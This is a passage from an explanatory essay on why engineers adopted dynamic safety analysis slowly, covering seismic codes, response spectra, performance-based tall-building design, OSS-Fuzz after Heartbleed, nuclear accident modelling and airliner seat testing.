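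In Danusso's example, the ground accelerates at up to 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of gravity. Four times that is roughly 1 g, so the house would have to resist a sideways force about equal to its weight. The panel had asked for a twelfth of that in the ground storey. Panetti thought Danusso's recommendations were exaggerated. Danusso had left out damping and yielding, and he had to make up the ground motion because no instrument recorded the acceleration of strong shaking until 1933.

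Reitherman's *Five Major Themes In the History of Earthquake Engineering* shows how badly such guesses could mislead. Freeman reported in 1930 that the most destructive shaking in Japan had a period of 1 to 1.5 seconds, and that leading engineers there kept their buildings' periods down to 0.5 or 0.6 seconds to avoid it. Later records showed that, at most sites, shaking affects buildings with those shorter periods more. Designers who used Freeman's figures in a correct dynamic calculation would therefore have chosen the wrong period for most sites.

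Danusso published his equations only after the decree, so the panel could not have rejected them. It had assumed from the outset that any dynamic analysis would be impractical. Later Italian engineers knew his work but did not use it. One of them, Priolo, cited Danusso's conclusions in 1930 but designed his own examples by the code, because nobody had measured how a building's acceleration depends on the ratio of the two frequencies. Sorrentino also blames a lack of academic interest and of practical applications. Italy's code ignored the stiffness of buildings until the mid-1970s.

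Danusso did not wait that long. In 1945 he began designing two steel pylons, each 224 metres high, to carry a power line across the Strait of Messina on what was then the world's longest span. Instead of using a recorded earthquake, he assumed five pulses of shaking at the pylon's own period of 2.5 seconds, so that each pulse would add to the sway. He also tested a 1:25 model on a shaking table. A designer could therefore work around missing data by assuming severe shaking if the structure was important enough to justify the effort and the extra steel, but designing an ordinary house this way would have cost too much.

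### Response spectra and modal analysis

In 1932 Maurice Biot, a Belgian doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), proposed a way to do the dynamic calculation once for each earthquake instead of once for each building. An analyst applies a recorded ground motion to a simple one-mass column with a period of, say, 0.1 seconds and notes only the largest response. The analyst then repeats this for columns with longer and longer periods. A graph of these peaks against the period is a response spectrum. To use it, a designer works out the period of a building and reads off the peak. If the damping is light, the peak acceleration A and the peak sway D are related by

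A = (2π/T)² · D

where T is the period. This is how the stiff and flexible buildings in the earlier example, with accelerations of 0.9 g and 0.2 g, came to sway by 6 cm and 45 cm.

Modal analysis extends the method to buildings with many floors. Such a building can sway in several patterns, or modes. In the slowest mode all the floors lean the same way, while in the next the upper floors lean one way as those in the middle lean the other. Each mode has its own period and behaves like a one-mass column, so the designer can read a peak for each from the spectrum. The peaks rarely occur at the same instant, and adding them would overstate the total. Designers usually take the square root of the sum of the squares instead:

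R ≈ √(R₁² + R₂² + R₃² + …)

If the first mode contributes 900 kN and the second 400 kN, the estimate is about 985 kN, rather than their sum of 1,300 kN. However, the New Zealand engineer Kelly (2004) points out in *Analysis Paralysis* that squaring removes the plus and minus signs, so the combined forces do not balance as real forces would at a single moment.

The response spectrum remained an academic method for about 40 years. Trifunac (2003), in *70-th Anniversary of Biot Spectrum*, attributes this to extremely laborious calculations and a lack of good records to apply them to. Biot submitted a paper on the idea 50 days before instruments first recorded strong ground acceleration, at Long Beach in March 1933. He later imitated a building's response with a weight on a twisting wire, a device that took about eight hours to produce one curve of 30 points. A similar device at Caltech would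 have taken about 7,000 minutes, or nearly five days without a break, to produce a full set of curves for one earthquake record.

Electrical analogue computers made the work about 30 times faster in the 1950s, and digital computers largely removed the difficulty in the 1960s. Even then, technicians needed about four days to turn one paper or film trace into numbers a computer could use.

Trifunac also compared some of the old curves with modern calculations from the same records. The discrepancies were so large that he advises caution with every spectrum from before the 1960s. An engineer who had adopted the method in 1940 would have spent heavily on unreliable answers, so the long delay in adopting it looks more like good judgement than complacency.

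The 1971 San Fernando earthquake in California ended the shortage of records. It triggered 241 instruments, more than 175 of them in the Los Angeles area, where many high-rise buildings had instruments on several floors. Researchers could then study how the spectrum changes with the soil, the size of the earthquake and the distance from it. Engineers widely accepted the method in the early 1970s.

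### How dynamics entered the codes

| Year | Code | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Italy | A sideways force set as a fixed fraction of weight |
| 1943 | Los Angeles | The fraction falls as the number of storeys rises |
| 1956 | San Francisco | The building's natural period enters the formula |
| 1957 | Soviet Union | Modal analysis becomes the main method, apparently for the first time in any code |
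| 1973 | Los Angeles | Dynamic analysis required for buildings above 16 storeys |
| 1978 | US model provisions | Modal analysis included for buildings |
| 1981 | Yugoslavia | Response history analysis required for very important buildings and for prototypes of mass-produced ones |
| 1991 | US Uniform Building Code | Procedures for nonlinear response history analysis |

Code writers first used dynamic research to improve the static rule. San Francisco's 1956 formula came from a 1951 report based on Biot's spectrum for a 1935 earthquake in Helena, Montana. The city's 1948 code had called for larger forces than was usual in northern California, and Trifunac reports that continued opposition from local engineers led to the search for consensus that produced the report. The new formula gave designers some of the benefit of dynamic analysis at almost no cost, which weakened the case for doing the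 full analysis.

This view does not easily explain the Soviet code. Trifunac's history of instruments and computers centres on California, where engineers had some of the earliest records and spectra. If data and tools alone decided adoption, California should have adopted modal analysis first, but US model provisions for buildings included it 21 years after the Soviet ones. Trifunac concentrates on his own state, so his account may understate what Soviet engineers had. Even so, the gap suggests that adoption also depends on who writes the code and how free they are to impose it.

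The American provisions of 1978 offer further evidence against this view. According to their commentary, engineers had already used modal analysis widely for very tall buildings, offshore drilling platforms, dams and nuclear power plants. The designers of ordinary buildings had access to the same computers and earthquake records. The difference was in how much each structure was worth and how much harm its failure would do. The drafters discouraged use of the provisions as a code until trials had shown that they were practical and what they would cost.

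Yugoslavia's 1981 rule for prototypes shows another way to lower the cost per building, even if the analysis itself gets no cheaper. A factory that makes the parts for hundreds of identical buildings can pay for one analysis and apply the result to all of them. The US Air Force had the same advantage when it tested a few B-47s to protect a fleet of more than 1,600.

The 1971 San Fernando earthquake fits both this explanation and the one about disasters. It supplied the missing records, but it also frightened engineers, because the peak ground acceleration was three times what most of them had thought possible. Los Angeles required dynamic analysis for tall buildings two years later. Comparing it with the 1933 Long Beach earthquake helps to separate the two effects. Both earthquakes led to new rules within a few years, but in 1933 legislators could only require buildings to withstand a static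 force, because engineers had no better method. By 1971 the instruments were in place and computers could process their records. The disasters help to explain when the rules changed, but the available data and tools explain why only the later rule required dynamic analysis.

### Cheap computers and uncommon analyses

If cost had been the main obstacle to nonlinear response history analysis, the method should have become routine once computers were cheap. Kelly reports that his firm tests its computers on a model of a 37-storey Auckland tower with 1,600 members that can yield. When engineers designed the tower in 1985, one nonlinear analysis took 30 hours on a $250,000 machine. By 2003 it took less than a minute on a $3,000 desktop. If the two machines had the same working life, the hardware cost of one analysis fell by a factor of about 150,000.

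Kelly wrote that nonlinear analysis was still not common in design offices, although one would expect it to be by then. This had changed only partly by the late 2010s. European designers very rarely used nonlinear response history analysis, Canadian designers did not use it for new buildings, and India's building code did not include it. Engineers used it mostly for special structures, such as buildings on flexible bearings that isolate them from the ground, and tall buildings whose developers wanted approval for designs outside the ordinary rules.

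Most offices instead used response spectrum analysis, which includes the motion but not the yielding, or pushover analysis, which became popular for existing buildings. In a pushover analysis, the engineer pushes a computer model sideways with a slowly growing force and notes which parts give way and in what order, which captures the yielding but leaves out the motion.

These shortcuts can be badly wrong. Kelly describes a seven-storey building whose end walls can rock on their foundations during an earthquake. Designers expected an elastic analysis, scaled to the overturning moment at which a wall begins to rock, to give the sideways force in that wall. A nonlinear dynamic analysis gave more than twice that force. Once the walls begin to rock, the forces on the building shift towards its lower floors, which an elastic analysis cannot reproduce.

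Kelly blamed the profession more than the computers. Software companies respond to what their customers ask for, and structural engineers had not asked for easy-to-use nonlinear programs. The most common programs had much the same core as 30 years earlier, and the more powerful general-purpose ones were expensive and hard to use efficiently. Kelly also wanted more graduate training. His firm developed and sold expertise in this kind of analysis, so he stood to gain from its wider use, but he was also well placed to see what stopped other firms.

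He also pointed to gaps in the test data. Laboratories had bent and broken many beams, columns and walls, but researchers had mostly processed the results into design rules for things like a member's strength. A nonlinear model also needs details that researchers often did not report, such as how stiff a member is after it yields and as the load comes off. The static method had shaped the data people collected, which made the dynamic method harder to adopt.

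Civil engineers also learned dynamics late. According to Reitherman, American civil engineers began taking courses in it years after mechanical and aeronautical engineers did. Berkeley taught the subject to civil engineers from the mid-1950s, but the textbook that grew out of those courses did not appear until 1975. Joseph Penzien, who co-wrote it, recalled speaking in the late 1950s to practising engineers who believed that a structure that began to yield in an earthquake would keep yielding until it collapsed. Engineers who believed that had no reason to pay for an analysis of yielding.

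The method did not spread when computing became cheap, but this refutes only a narrow version of the view, in which the cost of computing alone decides adoption. Computing was one part of the cost of an analysis, and the rest was mostly skilled labour and data. If computing makes up half the cost, making it free only halves the total, and further improvements in computers save nothing more.

### Forty-one predictions of one column

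A 2010 contest measured skill unusually directly. *A Full-Scale, Single-Column Bridge Bent Tested by Shake-Table Excitation* (Schoettler, Restrepo and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment behind it, the first shaking-table test of a full-size bridge column designed to current US earthquake rules. The concrete column was 1.2 metres across and 7.3 metres high and carried a 229-tonne block (Guner, *Numerical Modeling of the Shaking Table Tests of a Bridge Column*). The researchers shook it in one direction with six successive historical ground motions, without repairs, at peak accelerations between 0.20 and 0.53 g.

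The organisers invited engineers to predict the results without seeing them. Forty-one teams from 14 countries entered, and their members had master's degrees or doctorates. They received the exact dimensions of the column, the measured properties of its steel and concrete, and the ground motions. This removed the two largest uncertainties in ordinary design, so any differences between the predictions had to come mainly from how each team built and ran its model.

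The predictions still varied widely. On average over the six motions, the standard deviation was 39 per cent of the mean prediction for the largest displacement and 48 per cent for the largest acceleration. The median prediction was off by 5 to 35 per cent for displacement and 25 to 118 per cent for acceleration, depending on the test. The teams disagreed considerably even about the first motion, which was too weak to make the column yield.

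More elaborate models did not solve the problem, since teams that divided the column's cross-section into many fibres of steel and concrete could do about as well as teams that assumed all the yielding happened at a simple hinge. The results depended heavily on the analyst's experience. After the contest, Bianchi, Sousa and Pinho reviewed their own simulations to learn which choices had mattered, such as the element type, how finely they divided the column, and the material equations. Few design offices can compare their predictions with a real structure, because most buildings never experience the earthquake their designers analysed.

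A test with one column and six motions may be too harsh, however. *Shake table testing of a rocking podium* (2020) argues that designers need to predict the spread of responses over many possible earthquakes rather than the response to a particular one, since nobody knows which one will come. Researchers shook a metal slab on four tubular steel columns with two sets of 100 ground motions, and contestants did relatively well at predicting the distribution of the slab's displacements. Errors that are large in a single run can partly cancel over many runs, but only if the model is not wrong in the same direction each time. The podium is also much simpler than a concrete building, in which cracks, steel and joints all change as the shaking continues.

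The contest supports the claim that skill is a bottleneck, but it also gives engineers a good reason to keep the simpler method. Some entries were so inaccurate that they could have caused gross errors in a real design, and a quick check with a response spectrum and a one-mass model would have exposed them. An owner who pays a moderately skilled engineer for a nonlinear analysis may get a precise-looking answer that is worse than the code formula's. The formula's advantage is that code writers have spent decades adjusting it to buildings that survived. Helmut Krawinkler, a leading researcher on these methods at Stanford, argued that the simplest method that achieves its purpose is the best one. He expected good nonlinear analysis to prevent some bad designs but not to produce good ones.

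This defence does not help much with an unusual building like Kelly's, where the elastic method gave less than half the force. The owner of such a building needs a dynamic analysis by someone who can do it well, and such people are scarce. Cheaper software or computers do not make them less scarce, and may even encourage less skilled engineers to try.

### Fuzzing after Heartbleed

Software developers had a similar choice, but a large company removed much of the cost for them. Developers can check a program statically, by reading its code against a list of rules. They can also use fuzzing, which means automatically running the program on huge numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails. A modern fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random, and keeps any version that makes the program run code it hadn't reached before. It then changes those versions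 in the same way. Other tools, called sanitizers, detect errors that would not crash the program, such as reading memory it should not touch.

Fuzzing dates from the late 1980s, when Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin crashed many common Unix programs with random input. It was about 25 years old in April 2014, when researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that most secure websites use for encryption. A computer could send OpenSSL a short message, claim that the message was much longer, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the claimed length, so it returned the message followed by up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A fuzzer that sent false lengths could have triggered the error, but someone would have needed a sanitizer to notice it, because the program kept running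 normally.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, partly in response to the Heartbleed vulnerability. The service continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software for free. Developers still have to write and maintain a fuzz target, or harness, which is a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the right part of their code. They also have to fix the flaws it exposes.

Free computing did not persuade every project to join. Google (2017) also offered payments for connecting projects to the service, hoping to make fuzzing standard practice. The payments ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 per project and later totaled $600,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*. Like Kelly's engineers, the developers lacked time and skill more than they lacked computers.

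By May 2025 Google's OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects, according to the service's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. These totals do not show how many of the flaws were serious or how many the developers would have found anyway.

More recent work has also reduced the labour. Google used a large language model to write fuzz targets, which reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects, SC Media reports. They exposed 26 new vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One had been in OpenSSL for about two decades, so it had survived the attention that followed Heartbleed. The extra testing became possible because writing fuzz targets took less skilled labour,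 as this view predicts, and no new scare prompted it.

Developers can also adopt fuzzing without doing it well. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a research team's work in 2026 on existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. The team had earlier reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them after auditing the harnesses. When it repaired some broken harnesses, it found two more old flaws, one of which had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. Google counts a project with a faulty harness as an adopter in its totals, even though part of the project's code goes untested. Much of the benefit depends on who sets up the test, as it did in the bridge-column contest.

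Google's *From finding to fixing reducing maintainer burden with automated patches* acknowledges that each flaw found adds to the burden on a project's maintainers, who gain no security until they write a fix. Google has now connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI agent that drafts the repairs. The inequality should include the cost of those repairs in C.

The scare and the fall in price probably affected different people. Heartbleed gave Google, whose business depends on secure websites, a reason to pay for tests of software it did not own. The maintainers of that software, many of them volunteers, bear only a small share of the loss when a flaw harms its users. Even if they had come to think the danger was much greater, they would have had little financial reason to spend weeks on fuzzing. The free service, the payments and the ready-made targets probably mattered more to them. Google offered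 up to $20,000 per project three years after Heartbleed, which it would not have needed to do if alarm alone had been enough.

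## The view that developers adopt it for what it lets them build

In the 1990s, developers on the US west coast began to pay for nonlinear dynamic analysis of new apartment towers, although they could get approval without it under the building code's ordinary rules. They wanted to leave out the frame of heavy beams and columns that those rules required. Klemencic, Fry and colleagues (2012) explain in *Performance Based Seismic Design* that the frame would stand in the way of views from windows and balconies, for which buyers pay a premium.

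On this view, developers volunteer for costly analysis when it gets them permission to do something that the static rule forbids or makes expensive. This gain is G in the inequality C < s·Δp·L + G + F. If G is large enough, a developer will adopt the analysis even if it expects no reduction in danger.

Engineers first developed these methods to assess and strengthen old buildings, whose materials and layouts the rules for new construction did not cover. They then applied the methods to new towers that deliberately departed from those rules.

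### Height limits and the alternatives clause

A tower of this kind has a concrete core, a thick-walled shaft around the lifts and stairs that resists most of the sideways force. The columns near the edge mainly carry weight. US codes limit the height of such buildings in regions of strong earthquakes. According to seminar slides published by the Japan Concrete Institute (JCI, 2015), the limit is 240 feet (73 metres) if the building is not extremely prone to twisting and no single wall takes 60 per cent or more of the sideways force at its level. Otherwise it is 160 feet. Both limits are lower in the highest seismic category.

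The height limit for a building without a moment frame is a static design rule. To go higher under the ordinary rules, the developer must add such a frame, a set of beams and columns with rigid joints that backs up the core. The code sets no height limit for this combination, which engineers call a dual system.

The code also allows exceptions to its own limits. A clause quoted in *Performance-Based Seismic Design of Tall Buildings in the U.S* (Moehle, 2008) requires the building official to approve an alternative design that meets the code's intent and is "at least the equivalent of that prescribed in this code" in strength, safety and several other respects. The clause does not specify how a developer should prove equivalence. On the West Coast, the usual proof became performance-based design, in which the developer shows that a building meets stated safety goals instead of following every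 prescribed rule.

*The Tall Buildings Initiative* (Yang, Bozorgnia and Moehle, 2008) describes one large exception, a 60-storey tower in San Francisco at about three times the height limit for a core wall alone. Exceeding the limit has since become fairly routine. STRUCTURE magazine (2021) describes a later core-wall tower whose designers exceeded the 240-foot limit under the same clause and followed published guidelines for the analysis.

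### How a tower gets approval

Moehle and Klemencic's team describe much the same procedure:

1. The designers write a design criteria document. It lists the code rules they intend to break, the safety goals, the methods of analysis and any test data for new components. The building official and the reviewers approve it early.
2. Specialists work out the hazard at the site from the nearby faults and the soil. They estimate a moderate level of shaking, with a 50 per cent chance of occurring in 30 years, and an extreme level, usually with a 2 per cent chance in 50 years.
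3. They choose recorded ground motions from earthquakes of similar size and distance, and adjust them to fit the hazard. In 2008 engineers almost always used seven pairs, fewer than the eleven in the newer US procedure.
4. The engineers build a three-dimensional nonlinear model. They increasingly include the columns and floors that carry only weight, since these must follow the core as it sways.
5. They check the results. In the moderate shaking, no storey may lean by more than 0.5 per cent of its height, or about 1.5 cm in a three-metre storey. In the extreme shaking the limit is 3 per cent, or 9 cm, and no storey may lose more than a fifth of its strength.
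6. Peer review runs from the criteria document to the final analysis and details.

The checks treat ductile and brittle behaviour differently. A steel bar may stretch past its yield point, up to a set limit. A wall that could fail suddenly in shear, where sideways force slices through it, must typically be able to withstand 1.5 times the average shear force across the analysis runs.

### What the frame costs

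In *Seismic performance of reinforced concrete core wall buildings*, Tuna, Wallace and colleagues compared two engineering firms' designs for a hypothetical 42-storey tower in Los Angeles, with and without a frame. For each version, one design followed the building code except for its height limit, and another followed performance-based guidelines, so the frame and the analysis can be priced separately. A professional estimator priced the designs, and the researchers simulated earthquakes to estimate the yearly cost of repairs.

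| Design | Construction cost per sq ft | Median yearly repair cost | Permitted at this height? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core alone, code method | $326 | $326,000 | No |
| Core alone, performance-based | $332 | $282,000 | Yes, if the official approves |
| Core and frame, code method | $348 | $323,000 | Yes |
| Core and frame, performance-based | $411 | $269,000 | Yes, if the official approves |

A developer who wants the cheapest permitted tower has to compare $348 per square foot with $332. The $16 difference comes to $8 million on a tower of 500,000 square feet. The estimates already include additional design fees, so that saving is net of the cost of the analysis.

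The analysis itself saves no money. Leaving out the frame while keeping the code method cuts the cost by $22 per square foot, or $11 million. Switching to the performance-based method then adds $6 per square foot, or $3 million. Most of this $3 million is probably for concrete and steel, because the performance-based core has thicker and stronger walls. Engineers commonly allow about 500 extra hours for such a design. At an assumed $250 an hour, that would be $125,000, or 25 cents per square foot, before the reviewers' fees.

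If the frame stays, the performance-based method costs $63 more per square foot, or $31.5 million on the same tower. Değer and Wallace (2016), in *Seismic performance of reinforced concrete dual-system buildings*, also found that the method raised the construction cost of a 42-storey tower with a frame, while modestly reducing damage. The two studies share an author and use very similar hypothetical buildings, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

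The repair savings would not persuade a developer to spend this money. With the frame in place, the performance-based design saves $54,000 a year in repairs, so the extra construction cost would take centuries to recover. Repair costs leave out deaths, injuries and the loss of the building's use, but most of those losses would fall on people other than the developer. Repairs to the performance-based tower cost 25 per cent less with a frame than without one, according to the study's text, but its figures give a gap of about 5 per cent.

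The $326 design shows how much the explanation depends on the static rule. Without the code's height limit, the cheapest tower would be one with only a core, designed by the code method, and a developer would save $3 million by skipping the performance-based design. The developer chooses to ask for an exception, but the code requires the analysis to get one. G is therefore large only where a static rule forbids something valuable and officials enforce the rule.

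Real projects suggest the gain varies widely. ENR's *Skyscraper Performance Design Anxiety Is Turning Into Cautious Optimism* puts the saving at $5 to $7 per square foot, less than half the study's figure, and attributes much of it to leaving out the frame. Klemencic and colleagues report a larger benefit for a 54-storey hotel and residential tower in Los Angeles. A core of steel plates replaced the dual system and made the building lighter, so the design team could add four storeys and shorten construction by months. If the added storeys were similar in size to the other 50, they provided about 8 per cent more floor space to sell or let.

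Many of these figures come from people who sell the method. Klemencic is president of the engineering firm Magnusson Klemencic Associates, whose *Better Buildings with Performance-Based Seismic Design* advertises the removal of a "costly and spatially disruptive" frame. The firm's commercial interest is a reason to doubt the size of the savings, but its advertising is good evidence of what its clients want.

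### Delay and the first approvals

The saving on the frame did not persuade every developer at first, because nobody could predict how long approval would take. ENR reports that San Francisco approved one of the firm's first two designs after five years, on and off, and the other after a year and a half. A later ENR article, *Performance Design Guide Hailed as Big Step Forward*, puts the waits at about two years for the Infinity towers and one year for the 64-storey One Rincon Hill. The articles may count from different starting points.

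Delays on this scale can cost more than the frame. Suppose a developer has $40 million tied up in land and pays 8 per cent interest on it. Each year of waiting costs $3.2 million, so two and a half extra years use up the whole $8 million. The developer of 301 Mission, a 645-foot concrete tower in San Francisco, kept to a review process its engineer had used before. After the city approved the two designs by Klemencic's firm, the 301 Mission engineer chose the performance-based route for two other towers.

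Building officials had their own reasons to hesitate, since they had to approve something untried with many lives at stake, and engineers often disagreed in front of them. According to ENR's article *Jack P. Moehle*, at least one city refused to consider any performance-based tower. Moehle, a Berkeley professor who had reviewed several projects, organised the writing of common guidelines, which the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center (PEER) published in 2010. Klemencic predicted that the guidelines could cut approval time to about four months.

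San Francisco's building department also planned to require peer review for every building of 240 feet or more, including those that followed the code exactly. The requirement would remove one advantage of the static route, since a developer could no longer avoid outside reviewers by adding a frame.

Developers had a commercial motive from the start, but adoption spread as the guidelines made approval less expensive and its cost easier to predict. This also fits the view about data, tools and skills, except that the shortage was of an agreed way to judge the results.

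### Reactor accidents and extra power

US nuclear regulation is a second case. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor fuel escapes. Emergency systems must then flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel (the cladding) get too hot. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission limited the cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) and prescribed how reactor owners should calculate it.

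The prescribed assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. Owners had to assume that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that the fuel would give off 20 per cent more heat after shutdown, known as decay heat, than a 1971 industry standard predicted. These assumptions could limit a plant's output, because a reactor running at higher power starts the accident with hotter fuel. An owner whose calculation came out at 2,190 °F had almost no room to raise the power, even if engineers expected a real accident to be hundreds of degrees cooler.

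In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, let owners choose between the 1974 method and realistic simulation. Owners who chose realistic simulation had to estimate the uncertainty in the result and show a high probability (95 per cent, in the NRC's guidance) of staying within the limits. The change followed years of experiments, including loss-of-coolant tests on a small reactor in Idaho.

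Analysts later found a simple way to meet the 95 per cent test. They run the simulation 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. If more than 5 per cent of all possible outcomes were above the limit, the chance of seeing none in 59 runs would be less than

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If all 59 peak temperatures are below 2,200 °F, analysts can be about 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of possible peak temperatures are too. That confidence accounts only for the uncertainties they included in the model.

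The reward was permission to run the reactor at higher power. For a 1,000-megawatt plant that operates 90 per cent of the time, a 5 per cent increase produces about 394,000 extra megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $40 each, that is nearly $16 million a year before costs, enough to pay for a lot of analysis. The 1988 rule's share of the extra power that US plants later produced is hard to isolate, because owners also replaced turbines and other equipment. In 2000 a related NRC change let owners with more accurate instruments assume less than the extra 2 per cent of power in their safety analyses.

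The nuclear case only partly parallels that of tall buildings. Both nuclear methods simulate an accident moment by moment, so the rule already required owners to do dynamic analysis in 1974. The 1988 change let them replace fixed, pessimistic inputs with realistic ones. The case supports the claim that owners will pay for a better analysis in return for permission, but it does not show an industry giving up a static rule.

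### Trimming the safety margin

If developers pay for analysis because it lets them build more cheaply, engineers may use it to trim the safety margin. Klemencic told ENR that some people see performance-based design as a way to "cheat the code and cheapen the building". He said the opposite is true, because the engineering is so thorough.

In the 42-storey study, the performance-based design with only a core had stronger walls than the code design, but it had no backup frame. Its coupling beams, the short beams that join the wall sections above doorways, were weaker and had less reinforcement. The designers expected these beams to bend and absorb energy. In the study's most extreme shaking, which occurs on average once every 4,975 years, the sway between floors reached 4 per cent of the storey height in the towers without a frame and 2.5 per cent in those with one. Few codes require designers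 to consider such a rare event, but a backup frame is most useful when the shaking is worse than expected.

Elsewhere the analysis did reduce material. For a ten-storey hospital in Everett, Washington, Klemencic and colleagues report savings of 200 tons of steel in the beams and columns and a 25 per cent reduction in the gaps that let parts of the building move separately. ENR's *Paradigm Shift in Tall Building Wind Design Cuts Material Cost and Carbon* describes a similar method for wind that cut the cost of an Austin tower's concrete structure by 5 per cent. The engineers could compare the two designs directly because they had also prepared a conventional one in case the new method did not work. In both cases, some of the material saved may have been waste and some safety margin.

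Supporters of the method have been open about this. Ronald Hamburger, who chaired the group that wrote PEER's 2010 guidelines, told ENR that earlier projects had used somewhat arbitrary limits on how far components could yield. The new guidelines let designers go as far as the analytical model allows, which he said could bring "some substantial additional economy". The building's safety then depends more on the model.

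Designers also have a lot of freedom in how they use the model. In one study that Moehle reports, the standard deviation of the shear force in a core wall was about 30 per cent of the average. A designer who plans for the average plus one standard deviation must therefore make the wall 1.3 times as strong as one who plans for the average alone. Before there was written guidance, designers also measured a wall's strength in ways that differed by a factor of up to 1.5. Together, these choices mean that two engineers could run the same analysis of the same tower and specify walls whose strengths differ by a factor of up to 1.95. Yang and colleagues point out that if designers use the median result, half of the ground motions they chose will produce a higher one.

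The sharpest criticism comes from Paret, Freeman and Shuck (2017), three engineers at Wiss, Janney, Elstner, a firm that investigates damaged buildings. In *Performance-Based Design Procedures*, they wrote that they knew of no performance-based building that had been through an earthquake as strong as the one its designers planned for. Each new type of tower is therefore first tested with its occupants inside, and a developer cannot try it on a few people first, as AI companies can with a staged release. The three engineers also cite the poor results of blind prediction contests like the one on the bridge column.

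The most striking example from Paret and colleagues is an unfinished concrete tower in Las Vegas. The financial crisis and faults in the reinforcement stopped construction at the 26th of 48 planned floors. Several teams of leading experts then simulated the building in an earthquake. They used the same basic geometry and material strengths, and Paret and colleagues say the published guidelines supported all the teams' modelling methods. Some teams predicted total collapse with damage to neighbouring buildings, while others predicted modest damage needing only local repairs.

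These experts represented different parties, which may explain some of their disagreement. But a developer's engineer also has a client who prefers one answer. If reasonable assumptions can produce either result, a developer who wants approval can choose the ones that favor it.

The lack of real-world tests is a weaker reason to prefer the code. A San Francisco building official told ENR that the city's code was a one-size-fits-all document aimed at lower buildings, so its record with those buildings is little evidence of how well it works for a 60-storey tower. The argument from Paret and colleagues better supports caution about both methods than trust in the static one.

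The nuclear industry later found an omission of the kind critics fear. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, so old fuel is hotter at the start of an accident than new fuel at the same power. In 2011 the NRC warned plant owners that some realistic models left out this effect and could underestimate the peak temperature. All 59 runs of such a model would have had the same fault.

### Peer review and strength floors

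Peer review is the main remedy for convenient assumptions. PEER's *Guidelines for Performance-Based Seismic Design of Tall Buildings* (2017) call for one or more independent reviewers who are acceptable to the authority and experienced with ground motions and the relevant type of structure. Approving the criteria early also settles how the designers will measure strength.

Reviewers are not fully independent of the developer. Klemencic and colleagues say that the owner and design team usually choose the panel jointly with the building department, and that some cities accept a single reviewer. The review normally covers only the earthquake design, even where wind determines the size of the structure, and leaves out most parts that carry only weight. A review of the analysis would also not catch construction faults, which Paret and colleagues say can matter as much as the design. They add that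 ordinary site inspectors are poorly prepared for unusual systems.

The long delays in San Francisco show that reviewers and officials did not approve whatever developers sent them. The delays are poor evidence that review made the towers safer, because a dispute over methods can last a year without anyone finding a dangerous mistake. A better test would be to give reviewers designs with known faults and count how many they found, or to compare the changes they demanded with the damage in a later earthquake. The Las Vegas tower suggests that the outcome could also depend on which experts sit on the panel.

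A minimum strength requirement, by contrast, applies whatever the simulation predicts. PEER's 2010 guidelines dropped the code's strength calculation, including the minimum force that controls many tall designs, and the check for moderate shaking took over much of its role. That check limits the force in a member to 1.5 times its nominal strength. It uses a linear analysis, which outsiders can repeat more easily than the simulation.

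The evidence for this lower limit is fairly good, although it comes from very few designs. In the wider project behind the 42-storey study, the check for moderate shaking raised the design force at the base of the tower without a frame from 4,600 to 8,200 kips (thousands of pounds). A developer who used the performance-based route to avoid the frame therefore had to pay for a much stronger core than the code formula required. The lower limit restricted how much the walls could be trimmed, even though it allowed weaker coupling beams.

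Neither remedy settles how safe a tower should be. The guidelines are meant to give towers about the same chance of collapse as ordinary buildings, although a tower may hold hundreds of people. Moehle told ENR that his group could find no general justification for requiring towers to be safer. He had earlier noted that many lay people expect tall buildings to perform better than ordinary ones, and argued that governments should debate the question publicly when writing codes or local laws.

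## The view that laws and buyers must demand it

West Coast tower developers paid for nonlinear analysis because it let them avoid an expensive static rule. Most developers get no such reward. An airline that fitted crash-tested seats gained nothing it could sell, and a carmaker that crash-tested its doors did not win permission to build a new kind of car.

On this view, dynamic analysis rarely spreads by itself because the developer pays for it, while most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. A firm that tests voluntarily also has higher costs, so rivals that don't test can undercut it. In the inequality C < s·Δp·L + G + F, s is small and G is close to zero, so the firm will usually pay for testing only if a law or an insistent buyer raises F, the penalty for skipping it.

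Buyers who act alone may have little reason to demand dynamic safety analysis. In *Improved Seats in Air Carrier Transport Category Airplanes* (2002), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimated that better seats throughout the fleet would have prevented 68 deaths and 79 serious injuries between 1984 and 1998. It valued a life at $3 million and a serious injury at $0.5 million, for a total benefit of $243.5 million. Passengers boarded US airliners about 7.5 billion times in those years, so the better seats were worth about three cents per boarding. Even a passenger who knew all this would be unlikely to choose an airline for its seats, and nobody can tell by looking at a seat how it will behave in a crash.

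### Pulling a seat and crashing a seat

Since the 1950s, US airliner seats have had to withstand a forward force of nine times their loaded weight. To test this, engineers run a cable from a winch to the safety belt and pull. The FAA's *Improved Seats in Air Carrier Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) gives the example of a 100-pound seat with places for three people, each assumed to weigh 170 pounds:

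9 × (3 × 170 + 100) = 5,490 pounds

A "9g" seat can hold a force of 9g without breaking. The test does not show where a passenger's head will go, or whether the seat will stay attached when the floor buckles.

In 1988 the FAA kept the static test for new aircraft types and added two dynamic ones, with an instrumented dummy in every place:

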